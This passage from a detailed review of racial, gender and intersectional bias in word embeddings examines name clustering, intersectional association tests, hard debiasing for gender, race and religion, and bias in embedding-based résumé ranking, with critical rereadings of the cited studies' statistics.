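| Miguel, Violeta | 56% | 1986 | 70% Hispanic | tortillas, translator, undocumented |
| Kamal, Maryam | 65% | 1991 | 56% White, 32% Asian | mosque, shopkeeper, cricketer |
| Keith, Stan | 4% | 1976 | 86% White | beer, pundit, helmet |

Another group contained mostly Israeli names, such as Yael and Shai, which an American researcher might not have thought to test. Its words included "kosher", "rabbis" and "shekels".

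The fastText web vectors also separated names by gender, ethnicity and age. Hispanic names formed one group for women (Alejandra, Fabiola) and another for men (Gerardo, Pedro). A group of women's names that included Keisha and Kamilah was 29% Black, and a group of men's names included Dakari and Pernell. One group of women's names had an average birth year of 1972, and another had an average of 1993.

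Clustering the GloVe web vectors separated Hispanic names, with one cluster 67% Hispanic and another 41%, but no cluster was more than 15% Black. Swinger and colleagues write that clustering captured race in all three embeddings, which is true of GloVe only in a limited sense. Yet the racial names test shows a strong association in GloVe vectors trained on the web. A clustering program can therefore miss a group that matters because its names don't form their own cluster.

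The racial groups also depend on counting each name once, however many people have it. When the researchers sampled names in proportion to the population, most clusters split by gender and age, and a cluster could consist entirely of people called Michael. No group of Asian American first names appeared, though a largely Asian group appeared when they used surnames. The program needs less guidance than a WEAT, but the choice of names still determines which groups it can find.

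### Stereotypes that American crowd workers recognised

Many of the associations in word2vec reflect religion, food or place and are not insulting in themselves, but others are plainly stereotypes. Among words about crime, for example, word2vec associated names like Dashaun and Jamell with robbery and assault, and a group of mostly White names that sound European, such as Lucien and Marko, with tax evasion.

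The offensive results were of several kinds:

- **Slurs:** The output included slurs for Black, gay and transgender people and for people with intellectual disabilities.
- **Crime and immigration:** Hispanic names were close to terms for drug trafficking and illegal immigration.
- **Religious violence:** In fastText, a group with names like Ahmed and Yasmin was close to words for holy war and armed militants.
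- **Sexualised words:** These appeared with mostly Hispanic women's names in fastText and with young women's names in GloVe.

Some of these words may appear for innocent reasons. For example, GloVe placed "culpable" near Hispanic names, but "culpable" is also Spanish for "guilty", so Spanish text in the crawl could explain it.

Swinger and colleagues tested whether such associations match familiar stereotypes by asking US workers on Mechanical Turk about society's stereotypes, not their own beliefs. For each of the 12 highest-scoring topics in each embedding, at least 18 workers matched sets of three words to groups of names. They chose from about eight groups on average, so random guesses would be right about one time in eight.

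| Vectors | Significant associations | Workers' most common choice matched the program's | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText, web | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe, web | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The agreement is far above chance, which is good evidence that the program finds associations Americans recognise. GloVe produced the most associations but the lowest agreement, perhaps because its groups were harder to tell apart.

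The percentages probably overstate how widely people share these stereotypes. Only workers who could sort more than half of 36 names into the right groups took part, and people passed that test 37% of the time. Workers also earned a bonus for agreeing with one another. The figures count the most common answer, which may have come from a minority of workers. Workers could also match "tortillas" to Miguel and Violeta because they knew about food, without relying on a stereotype about people.

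Swinger and colleagues also tested whether deleting names from a document would remove the problem. In word2vec, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", an American football position, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A program that ranks job applicants could therefore treat a sport on a résumé as a sign of gender or race. The team checked pairs of groups across pairs of topics and found this kind of alignment in 97% to 99% of cases. Some alignment is expected because their word-selection program had picked all these words for their closeness to the same names, but the result still means that deleting names is not enough.

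### What separate race and gender scores miss

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw set out the theory of intersectionality in 1989. It holds that race and sex can combine to produce forms of discrimination that neither produces alone. Separate scores for race and gender can't detect these combined effects. The invented figures below give each of the four groups an average association score, and a higher score means that the group's names are closer to pleasant words.

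| Pattern | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Racial gap, men | Racial gap, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap for both sexes | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gap mostly among men | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gap only among women | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

In every row, White names average 0.08 and Black names 0.02, while women's names average 0.07 and men's 0.03. So in each row a test of race alone finds a gap of 0.06, and a test of gender alone finds a gap of 0.04 in favour of women. But Black women have the lowest score in the last row and the second-lowest in the other two. The original racial names test mixed men's and women's names, so its result is compatible with any of these patterns.

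Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, separated the four groups, using 12 names for each. They tested four language models whose word vectors vary with the sentence: ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2. They ran the WEAT 1,000 times with different sentences from Reddit comments and combined the effect sizes into a weighted average. A positive average means White names are closer to pleasant words.

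| Model | White men, Black men | White women, Black women |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| BERT | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| GPT-2 | −0.34 | −0.20 |

The racial gap follows no consistent pattern across models. In ELMo, it is almost entirely among men. In BERT, it is slightly larger among women, and in GPT-2, Black names of both sexes are closer to pleasant words. The results also depend on the sentences used. When the researchers used the same sentences for all four models, the ELMo figures became 0.50 for men and 0.27 for women.

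A name linked to two disadvantaged groups doesn't always score worse than a name linked to neither. In ELMo, Black women's names were closer to pleasant words than White men's names were (d = −0.35), because women's names were closer to pleasant words in general.

Newer models are similarly sensitive to context. Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Japanese model Swallow questions about people with several social attributes. The same combination of attributes led to biased answers in some contexts but not in others. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that answers can remain uneven across combined groups even when the measured disparities between them are low.

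### Names that fit both categories poorly

A group defined by both race and gender, such as Black women, can also be less typical of each category. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, tested whether GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news represent "woman" as implicitly White and "Black" as implicitly male.

Each test used 10 names from one group, 10 from another and 10 words for a concept, such as words for women. Lepori calculated how much each pair of these 30 vectors differed, then used rank correlation to measure how well the results fitted two idealised patterns. In one, the first group of names clusters with the concept words while the second stays apart. In the other, the groups swap places. He repeated this with 100 random samples and compared how well the two patterns fitted.

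| Concept | Names compared | Fit if the first group clusters with the concept | Fit if the second group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Black women, Black men | 0.375 | 0.176 |
| Female | Black women, White women | 0.091 | 0.669 |
| Black | Black women, Black men | 0.174 | 0.298 |

The first row shows that the vectors associate Black women's names with women more than they do Black men's names. But Black women's names are much farther from the female words than White women's names are, and somewhat farther from the words for Black people than Black men's names are.

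The last result is the weaker one. The words for the Black concept were mostly country names, such as those in Africa, and men's names may be closer to country names simply because news about politics and sport mentions more men. The rarity of Black women's names could also weaken their link to female words. Still, the difference in the female test is large, so a gender test that uses mostly White women's names, as the career and family test does, may not describe Black women well.

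### Associations with Black women or Mexican American women only

Guo and Caliskan also tried to identify the individual words that vectors associate with a combined group, such as Black women. Some of these associations come from race or gender alone. Others, which they call emergent, are specific to the combined group. In their word lists, "loud" is a stereotype of Black people in general and of Black women, while "confident" and "unfeminine" are stereotypes of Black women only.

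Their method uses the GloVe vectors from Common Crawl and the single-word score that Caliskan and colleagues had used to compare occupations with employment figures. To find words for Black women, it proceeds as follows:

1. Score each word on whether it is closer to Black women's names than to the names of another group, such as White men. Repeat this for every other combination of race and gender.
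2. Keep the words that score above a threshold in at least one comparison. These are the intersectional associations.
3. Score the remaining words on gender alone, comparing women's names with men's, and on race alone, comparing Black names with those of other races.
4. Remove any word that scores above the threshold for gender or race alone. The words that are left are the emergent associations.

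(The printed formula for step 4 combines the remaining lists with a union, which would keep a word linked to race as long as it wasn't also linked to gender. The description requires an intersection, which keeps only words that pass both checks.)

The researchers validated the method on 98 words. Most came from a 2013 survey by Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau, in which people described groups in their own words, and the rest were names of insects. The method had to classify each word by whether it belonged on the survey's list for Black women or Mexican American women.

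| List | Words on the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, intersectional | 14 | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Mexican American women, intersectional | 13 | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| Black women, emergent | 9 | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Mexican American women, emergent | 6 | 65.3% | 93.9% |

In all four tests, the method is less accurate than a program that rejects every word, as the last column shows. Such a program would do well because most of the 98 words don't belong on any given list. Guo and Caliskan instead compare the method's accuracies with chance rates of 6% to 14%, which are only the share of words that belong on each list and make the method look excellent.

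Accuracy can understate a method's usefulness, because a program that rejects every word can score well without finding any stereotypes. For Black women's intersectional associations, an accuracy of 81.6% means 80 correct decisions and 18 errors. If the method found all 14 words on the list, it also wrongly selected 18 others, so at best 44% of its selections were correct. For emergent associations with Mexican American women, the best possible figure is 15%. The actual figures may be lower, since the accuracies don't show how many listed words the method found.

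The researchers also used the same 98 words to set the thresholds. For each test, they chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between the share of listed words selected and the share of other words selected, so accuracy on new words could be worse. Removing associations that race or gender explains is a sound idea, but this validation gives little reason to trust a list of emergent stereotypes that the method produces by itself.

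The researchers also conclude that associations with Black and Mexican American women are the strongest of all the social biases they measured. Their results only partly support this. In the tests with randomly chosen sentences, the largest effect for a combined group in BERT was 0.86, below the 0.92 for career and family. The tests also compared minority women with White men, using words chosen to fit those two groups, which made a large effect more likely than in a racial test that used general pleasant and unpleasant words.

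### Sorting traits by two axes at once

In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method called Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE), which works with any groups for which there are suitable words. It uses a list of 12 words for each group instead of names. The list for the upper end of the class axis, for example, includes "rich", "wealthy" and "affluent". The list for White people includes nationality words such as "American", because people often associate being American with being White.

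For each trait, such as "kind", the procedure calculates the average cosine similarity to the words for men and subtracts the average similarity to the words for women. It does the same for White and Black, or for rich and poor. The two differences are the trait's coordinates on a graph with four quadrants. If "kind" scored −0.02 for gender and 0.03 for race, it would fall in the quadrant for White women.

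The researchers validated the procedure on 143 occupations, using 2022 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They placed each occupation in a quadrant based on whether most of its workers were women and whether White or Black workers were overrepresented. The quadrants in the Common Crawl GloVe vectors were roughly similar in size.

| Group | Occupations, official figures | Occupations, GloVe |
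|---|---|---|
| White men | 48% | 59% |
| Black men | 10% | 12% |
| White women | 37% | 20% |
| Black women | 5% | 9% |

Charlesworth and colleagues treat these distributions as matching because the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). That interpretation is generous, since the vectors link only about half as many occupations to White women as the official figures do.

Individual occupations are a better test. The vectors put 57% of them in the correct quadrant for race and gender, 47% for gender and class, and 51% for race and class. The researchers report that none of these is significantly better than chance, but they appear to have used 50% as the chance level, which would be right for two categories, not four. Shuffling the vectors' labels at random would get about 37%, 27% and 37% correct, so the procedure did better than the researchers thought.

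It did even better on occupations with a clear demographic profile, such as those with fewer than 30% or more than 70% women, getting 69% to 70% correct. The published statistics imply that these tests covered only 27 to 42 occupations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Which groups receive the most traits

For the main experiment, Charlesworth and colleagues took the 50 most positive and 50 most negative personality traits from a longer list and counted how many fell in each quadrant. They compared the Common Crawl vectors with two sets trained on Wikipedia and with vectors from BERT, which they tried extracting in three ways.

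| Vectors | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 59% | 6% | 30% | 5% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46% | 10% | 21% | 23% |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40% | 15% | 24% | 21% |
| BERT, three methods | 26% to 35% | 2% to 9% | 45% to 61% | 6% to 19% |

In the Common Crawl vectors, White men receive by far the most traits and Black women the fewest. The researchers interpret this as a sign that White men are the default in English text and Black women are invisible in it. They also describe the three sets of static vectors as consistent. White men do come first in all three, but Black women are nearly absent only in the Common Crawl set. In the two Wikipedia sets, Black women receive more traits than Black men and about as many as White women.

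The combined figures for race and gender add little to the separate ones. Overall, 65% of traits are closer to words for men, and 89% are closer to words for White people. If the two were independent, 58% of traits (0.65 × 0.89) would be associated with White men and 4% (0.35 × 0.11) with Black women. The actual figures are 59% and 5%.

With static vectors, FISE measures race and gender separately and then puts the two results on one graph. It never measures how close a trait is to Black women as a group, so it could not distinguish the three patterns in the invented table of names. The researchers acknowledge that crossing two independent axes may not suit theories in which combined identities are more than the sum of their parts.

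The counts are also weak evidence of how people describe each group. A trait counts as White if its average similarity to the White words is even slightly higher. If words like "American" are closer to most of the vocabulary than the words for Black people are, nearly every trait will count as White. Word frequency and the use of "black" and "white" as colours could both contribute to this. The researchers used long word lists to reduce the influence of other meanings, and lists of only four words per group gave similar overall results.

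### Which groups receive the most positive traits

To compare the kinds of traits in the four quadrants, the researchers first shifted and rescaled each axis so that its average was zero, which gave the quadrants more similar numbers of traits. They then calculated the share of positive traits in each quadrant, again using the Common Crawl vectors.

| | White | Black | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
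| Rich | 78% | 69% | 70% | 78% |
| Poor | 26% | 21% | 28% | 18% |

Class makes by far the largest difference to the share of positive traits, which is highest for rich White people and rich women and lowest for poor women. Traits for rich people are also more often warm, although surveys tend to find that people see the rich as competent but cold. Charlesworth and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which one good quality leads people to assume others. Other meanings of "poor" and "rich" may explain part of the class difference, as with Rozado's class axis.

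The differences are much smaller for race and gender combined, with 56% of traits positive for White men, 50% for White women, 48% for Black women and 43% for Black men. Judging from these percentages, each group has only 18 to 34 traits. If three of the negative traits for Black men had been positive, their percentage would have matched that of White men, so the order of the four groups is uncertain.

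The traits associated with White men were also more common words, appearing about 14,000 times per billion words, compared with about 2,600 for those associated with Black women. The researchers see this as further evidence that powerful groups dominate everyday language. But the experiments on scrambled text showed that frequency alone can move common words closer to words for men, so this pattern may not reflect how people write about the groups.

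BERT could in principle capture combinations directly, because the researchers gave it sentences such as "This is a rich Black woman" that state race, gender and class together. White women received the most traits in all three BERT versions, and the researchers suggest that the model may give more attention to unexpected pairings of high and low status. The calculation can't test this because it averages across groups. To measure class, for example, it takes the difference between rich and poor separately for White men, White women, Black men and Black women, then averages the four results. The average doesn't show whether being rich changes the associations of Black women differently from those of White men.

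## Removing gender, race and religion from the same vectors

Developers can try to remove unwanted associations from word vectors before using them, a process called debiasing. Researchers developed the main method for gender and later applied it to race and religion. The same calculation changes the scores in the intended direction for all three, but much of the association survives in parts of the vectors that the method does not change. Researchers have also tested the result far less thoroughly for race than for gender.

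### Neutralising and equalising

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used word2vec vectors from Google News, scaled to length 1. They built a gender axis, g, also of length 1, from ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". A simpler axis from "he" to "she" ranked occupations similarly in the Google News vectors and in GloVe vectors from a web crawl (rank correlation 0.81), so the pattern is not limited to news.

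Their main method, hard debiasing, has two steps. The first, neutralising, applies to every word that isn't male or female by definition. It removes the word's gender component and scales the rest back to length 1:

w′ = (w − w_g) / |w − w_g|, where w_g = (w · g)g.

The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". If μ is the average of the two vectors, μ_g is its gender component and ν = μ − μ_g, each word becomes

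w′ = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) × (w_g − μ_g) / |w_g − μ_g|.

Both words now have the same non-gender part, ν, and their gender parts are equal in size and opposite in direction.

Suppose each vector has two numbers and the gender direction g is (1, 0). The first number is then the gender component, and positive values are female.

| | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.60, 0.80) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
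| grandmother | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.71, 0.70) |
| grandfather | (−0.60, 0.80) | (−0.60, 0.80) | (−0.71, 0.70) |
| Cosine of "babysit" and "grandmother" | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Cosine of "babysit" and "grandfather" | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Neutralising alone leaves "babysit" closer to "grandfather" than to "grandmother", because the vectors for the two grandparents also differ in their second number. Equalising removes that difference. With only two numbers, every neutralised word would end up at (0, 1) or (0, −1), but real vectors have 299 other dimensions that distinguish words.

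Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to find 218 gendered words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases. They also proposed a milder version, soft debiasing, which applies one transformation to all the vectors. They chose the transformation to balance shrinking the gender component of neutral words against preserving the dot products between words.

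In a test of hard debiasing, a program generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y", and crowd workers judged them. Most workers considered 19% of the analogies stereotyped before debiasing and 6% afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed, so the vectors remained about as useful as before.

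The same vectors also contained racial stereotypes. On an axis from "minorities" to "whites", the occupations closest to "whites" included "parliamentarian" and "lawyer", while those closest to "minorities" included "butler" and "footballer". Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their formulas for word sets of any size so that the formulas could cover race and religion, but left removing racial bias to future work.

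### Three groups instead of two

For *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019), Manzini, Lim and colleagues trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences that US users had posted on Reddit, then debiased the vectors separately for gender, race and religion.

For race and religion, the method replaces word pairs with sets of three, such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian", or "synagogue", "church" and "mosque". It subtracts each set's average vector from the vectors of its members, pools the results and finds the few directions that account for most of the variation. These directions form the bias subspace, which replaces the single gender axis in the formulas.

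One direction is usually too few to capture the differences among three groups. If the groups' vectors form the corners of a triangle, removing the horizontal direction flattens the triangle into a vertical line, on which the groups can still differ. Removing the vertical direction as well brings the corners together. With more than one direction, there is also no single scale with one group at each end, so Manzini and colleagues could measure the size of a word's racial component but not place the word between two extremes.

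The race sets cause a further problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. Equalising should make a neutralised word equally close to every member of a set, but this can fail if a member also belongs to another set. "Asian" is in three of the five race sets, and "black", "caucasian", "africa" and "asia" are in two each. If a program equalises the sets one after another, it moves these shared words again after matching them with the other members of an earlier set. The gender pairs and religion sets have no overlaps.

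The choice of words also limits what the race results can show. The sets contain group labels and continents but no first names, even though most of the evidence of racial bias in word vectors comes from first names. Removing the difference between "black" and "caucasian" does not necessarily change how close "Lakisha" is to unpleasant words.

### Mean average cosine distance

A WEAT compares two groups, so Manzini and colleagues devised a measure for any number of them, mean average cosine distance (MAC). (They call it a similarity, but their formula calculates a distance.) For a group word t and a list A of stereotyped attributes, they first calculate

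S(t, A) = mean of (1 − cos(t, a)) over all a in A.

MAC is the average of S over every group word and every list. A value of 1 means an average cosine of 0, or no association, and lower values mean the group words are closer to the words in the lists.

| Theme | Before | After hard debiasing | p | After soft debiasing | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | < 0.001 | 0.747 | < 0.001 |
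| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.030 | 0.985 | < 0.001 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | < 0.001 | 0.894 | 0.007 |

Hard debiasing reduced the average cosine similarity from 0.377 to 0.300 for gender, from 0.108 to 0.075 for race and from 0.141 to 0.066 for religion. The race result is the weakest statistically and would not remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons.

MAC never subtracts one group's score from another's, so the starting values can't show that gender bias is much stronger than racial bias, although they seem to. If "he" and "she" both have a cosine of 0.40 with "teacher", the average distance is 0.60, even though the two words are equally close to "teacher". If "caucasian" has a cosine of 0 with "criminal" and "black" has one of 0.20, the average distance is 0.90, which looks almost unbiased despite the gap. The same problem appears after hard debiasing, which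 should make "he" and "she" equally close to every neutralised occupation, yet the gender score is still only 0.700.

The word lists also differ. The gender test compares words like "son" and "aunt" with occupations. Both are words for people, which tend to be close to one another whatever the stereotype. The race test includes the colour words "black" and "white", as well as "europe" and "africa", which are less like "manager" or "runner".

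Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak showed how much this matters when they reanalysed the same lists with two control groups, one of neutral words and one of ordinary human attributes. Their Bayesian model estimates each group word's average distance from four sets of words: its own group's stereotypes, other groups' stereotypes, human attributes and neutral words. They assume that the averages for each set cluster around a shared value, which keeps a few odd pairs from distorting the estimate for one word.

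In the Reddit vectors, gender words had a distance of about 0.6 from the stereotypes of both their own gender and the opposite one, compared with about 0.9 from the control words. The low MAC for gender therefore comes mainly from gender words being generally close to occupations. Race words were also closer to stereotypes than to the controls, again with no clear difference between a group's own stereotypes and those of other groups.

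It is also doubtful that 1 is the ideal MAC. For religion, a MAC of 0.859 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.14, which Manzini and colleagues treated as a sign of bias. But Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that only 56% of the cosines for neutral words were within 0.14 of zero, so many harmless pairs are further from zero.

Manzini and colleagues also checked whether the debiased vectors still worked for labelling parts of speech, recognising names and dividing sentences into phrases. They report small losses on the first task and small gains on the other two. The gains for religion can't be correct as printed, since adding them to the original scores gives totals above the maximum of 1.

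### Gender associations that remain

Removing one direction changes most similarities very little. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.55 and each has a gender component of 0.3. That component contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the cosine. Neutralising both words lowers the cosine to (0.55 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 0.51. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to other jobs that people associate with women.

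Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about such indirect bias. In the original vectors, "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations most closely associated with "softball" rather than "football". Both dropped out of the top five after debiasing, but "bookkeeper" stayed. The researchers called the improvement promising but had no general way to measure it.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) ran four tests on the hard-debiased word2vec vectors and on a 2018 version of GloVe by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues. That version is trained to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector so that users can drop it. Two of the tests check whether a program can still separate words that originally leaned male from words that leaned female. The other two correlate a word's original gender lean with the share of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

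| Test | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | GloVe, standard | GloVe, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters, accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifying 4,000 new words, accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Lean and neighbours, all words, correlation | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Lean and neighbours, professions, correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

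Guessing would give about 50% accuracy in the first two tests. For the classification test, the program learned from 1,000 other words. The career and family test also still gave significant results in both sets of debiased vectors, as did versions of the mathematics and science tests that used men's and women's names instead of words like "he" and "she".

These results show that a program could still treat male-leaning and female-leaning words differently, though not all of the remaining structure is a stereotype. The most strongly male-leaning words included "rookie" and "training_camp", and the most strongly female-leaning included "bra" and "breastfeeding". Sports words would cluster together even in text that never mentioned gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are close because both concern mathematics.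 A method that removed every such similarity would also remove much of what makes the vectors useful.

Joseph and Morgan also criticised the evaluation, by testing different words. For identities from the original debiasing study, positions on the gender axis of the hard-debiased vectors had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's beliefs. For identities from Joseph and Morgan's own survey, the correlation was 0.4. They concluded that a method can seem successful because researchers test it on the same kind of words they had in mind when they designed it, mostly occupations.

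The conclusion is reasonable, but these two numbers are weak support for it. The paper's p-value for the first correlation, 0.84, fits a sample of only about 20 identities, which is too few to reliably distinguish 0.05 from 0.4. The paper's list also includes six family words, such as "mother", that are male or female by definition. Hard debiasing deliberately keeps the gender of such words, so if these six were part of the check, they alone could produce a correlation of 0.4.

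### Race and religion after debiasing

Manzini and colleagues repeated the neighbour test for several groups. For each profession, they counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours leaned towards a religious group, then correlated the count with the profession's original lean. They published these correlations only for religion.

| Directions removed | "jew" | "christian" | "muslim" |
|---|---|---|---|
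| None | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

Removing a second direction helped in all three cases, as the triangle example suggests, but removing a third helped almost no further. The correlations remained high throughout. The problem that Gonen and Goldberg found for gender therefore extends to religion. It probably extends to race too, because the method is the same, but the paper has no comparable figures for race.

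Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak examined race in a debiased version of the Reddit vectors. On average, race words were now about as close to their own group's stereotypes as to those of other groups. This came mainly from large changes to "asian" and "asia", which may have moved so much because both belong to several of the overlapping sets. Most other words kept roughly the same pattern as before. The share of ordinary human attributes with a cosine near zero also fell from 67% to 55%, so debiasing gave race words new associations with words that had needed no correction.

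After debiasing for religion, distances from stereotypes moved on average towards those of neutral words. For "christian" and "jew", the order of their own and other groups' stereotypes reversed, but for "muslim" the pattern of stereotypes stayed the same.

Removing gender does not remove race either. Swinger and colleagues ran their program, which groups first names, on the hard-debiased word2vec vectors. Five of the 12 groups had been more than 85% male or female in the original vectors, but only two were after debiasing, and the two most male groups no longer had any significant associations. But names like Shaneka and Dondre now formed a group that was 49% female and 49% Black, and the words associated with it included "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault" and "felonious assault". In the original vectors, those three terms had been associated with a group that was 95% male. A developer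 who checked only for gender bias could have considered the debiased vectors safe.

Joseph and Morgan give a similar example with age. An earlier study found that ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of vectors that combines text with a database of facts, had the least gender bias. But in Joseph and Morgan's comparison, it was the only set whose word positions consistently correlated well with people's beliefs about age, so it could be the most likely to reproduce age stereotypes.

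### Debiasing race and gender together

Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, tried to debias combined groups, such as Black women. They made more than 1,600 combined vectors, each from the vectors for a gender word and a race word. In one version they added the two vectors, and in the other they placed them end to end to make a vector of 600 numbers.

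They removed directions for warmth and competence, the two scales from research on stereotypes, rather than a race or gender axis. They built each direction from 15 pairs of opposites, such as "genuine" and "fake" for warmth. With this method, a developer doesn't need to define an axis for every group in advance.

Two tests measured the results. The coherence test ranks how similar groups are to words for warmth and competence, then correlates the rankings from before debiasing with those from after. The quality test gives the share of analogies that the vectors complete correctly. The figures below are averages over three removal methods.

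| Vectors | Coherence, race only | Coherence, gender only | Coherence, combined | Quality, race only | Quality, gender only | Quality, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.999 | 0.190 | 0.237 | 0.111 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 0.920 | 0.883 | 0.998 | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.127 |

Kocadag and colleagues conclude that the approach extends to combined groups without much damage to the vectors. But neither test measures how much bias the approach removed, and a method that changed nothing would get a perfect coherence score. A score of 0.999 could even indicate that bias remains. If the original vectors placed Black women far from "friendly" compared with other groups, nearly the same ranking would remain after debiasing.

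A more basic limitation of the added vectors is that debiasing the sum of "Black" and "woman" cannot remove a stereotype that applies only to Black women. The sum contains only what the two words' separate vectors contain, and removing a direction from it gives the same result as removing that direction from each vector and then adding them.

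## Hiring: name vectors, résumé ranking and current embedding models

Some recruitment software turns résumés and job descriptions into vectors and ranks applicants by how close their résumé's vector is to the job's. Bias in the vectors can affect who gets an interview, and researchers can compare the rankings with the results of field experiments on employers. In the most detailed test of such rankings, résumés with White names usually ranked higher than identical résumés with Black names, but the pattern reversed when the White names were as rare as the Black ones.

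### Name vectors as a substitute for data on race and gender

Developers who want to reduce bias in hiring software often have no record of applicants' race, and the law may limit how they use such records. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues used vectors of people's names instead in *What's in a Name?* (2019). They averaged the fastText web vectors of each person's first and last names and sorted the results into 12 clusters. As in Swinger and colleagues' study of first names, the clusters partly followed race and gender: three were mostly non-White, two were mostly female and one was mostly male.

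Their method adds a penalty while a program learns to predict people's occupations. For person i, let p_i be the probability the program gives to the person's true occupation, and let n_i be the name vector. Within each occupation, the penalty is the length of the vector

average of (p_i − average p) × (n_i − average n).

If the program recognises surgeons called John more confidently than surgeons called Maria, its probabilities vary with the name vectors and the penalty rises. The program needs names only during training, so an employer can later use it without them.

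The researchers measured bias by comparing how often the program was right about each group. If it recognises 80% of male surgeons and 60% of female surgeons, the gap is 0.20. The table shows the root mean square of these gaps, which gives large gaps more weight. The income task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Data | Penalty | Average accuracy | Gender gap | Racial gap |
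|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | 79.5% | 0.299 | 0.120 |
| Income | Yes | 79.0% | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| Biographies | No | 78.8% | 0.173 | 0.051 |
| Biographies | Yes | 77.9% | 0.169 | 0.048 |
| Biographies without first names and pronouns | No | 78.5% | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Biographies without first names and pronouns | Yes | 77.5% | 0.108 | 0.046 |

The penalty worked well on the income data, but that test was easy because the program received each person's race and gender directly and the researchers had invented first names to match. The penalty hardly helped on real biographies. Deleting first names and pronouns reduced the gender gap far more but left the racial gap almost unchanged. The racial figures are uncertain because the researchers guessed each person's race from their names, and wrong guesses tend to make a gap look smaller.

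The program treated each biography as a list of words and did not use word vectors. Its bias came from the biographies it was trained on, so removing bias from word vectors would not have prevented it.

### Ranking identical résumés under different names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three text-embedding models, which give a whole document a single vector. All three (E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral) derive from the language model Mistral-7B. The experiment had four steps:

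1. The researchers collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions for nine occupations, such as chief executives, engineers and secondary school teachers.
2. They made copies of each résumé with different names at the top. The main lists had 20 first names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The surname was always Williams, which is common among both Black and White Americans.
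3. They calculated the cosine similarity between each copy and each job description for the same occupation.
4. They selected the closest 10% of copies for each job description and tested whether the groups appeared equally often.

The ranking measures relevance to some extent. Résumés without names were closer to job descriptions from their own occupation than to those from other occupations, by an average of 0.044.

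Three models and nine occupations give 27 tests for each comparison. The table shows the share of tests in which one group had a significant advantage.

| First group, second group | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's, women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men, Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
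| White women, Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women, Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women, White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

(The percentages in the first row can't come from 27 tests, since 8.6% of 27 is not a whole number. They would fit 81 tests, perhaps because the researchers combined several selection thresholds.)

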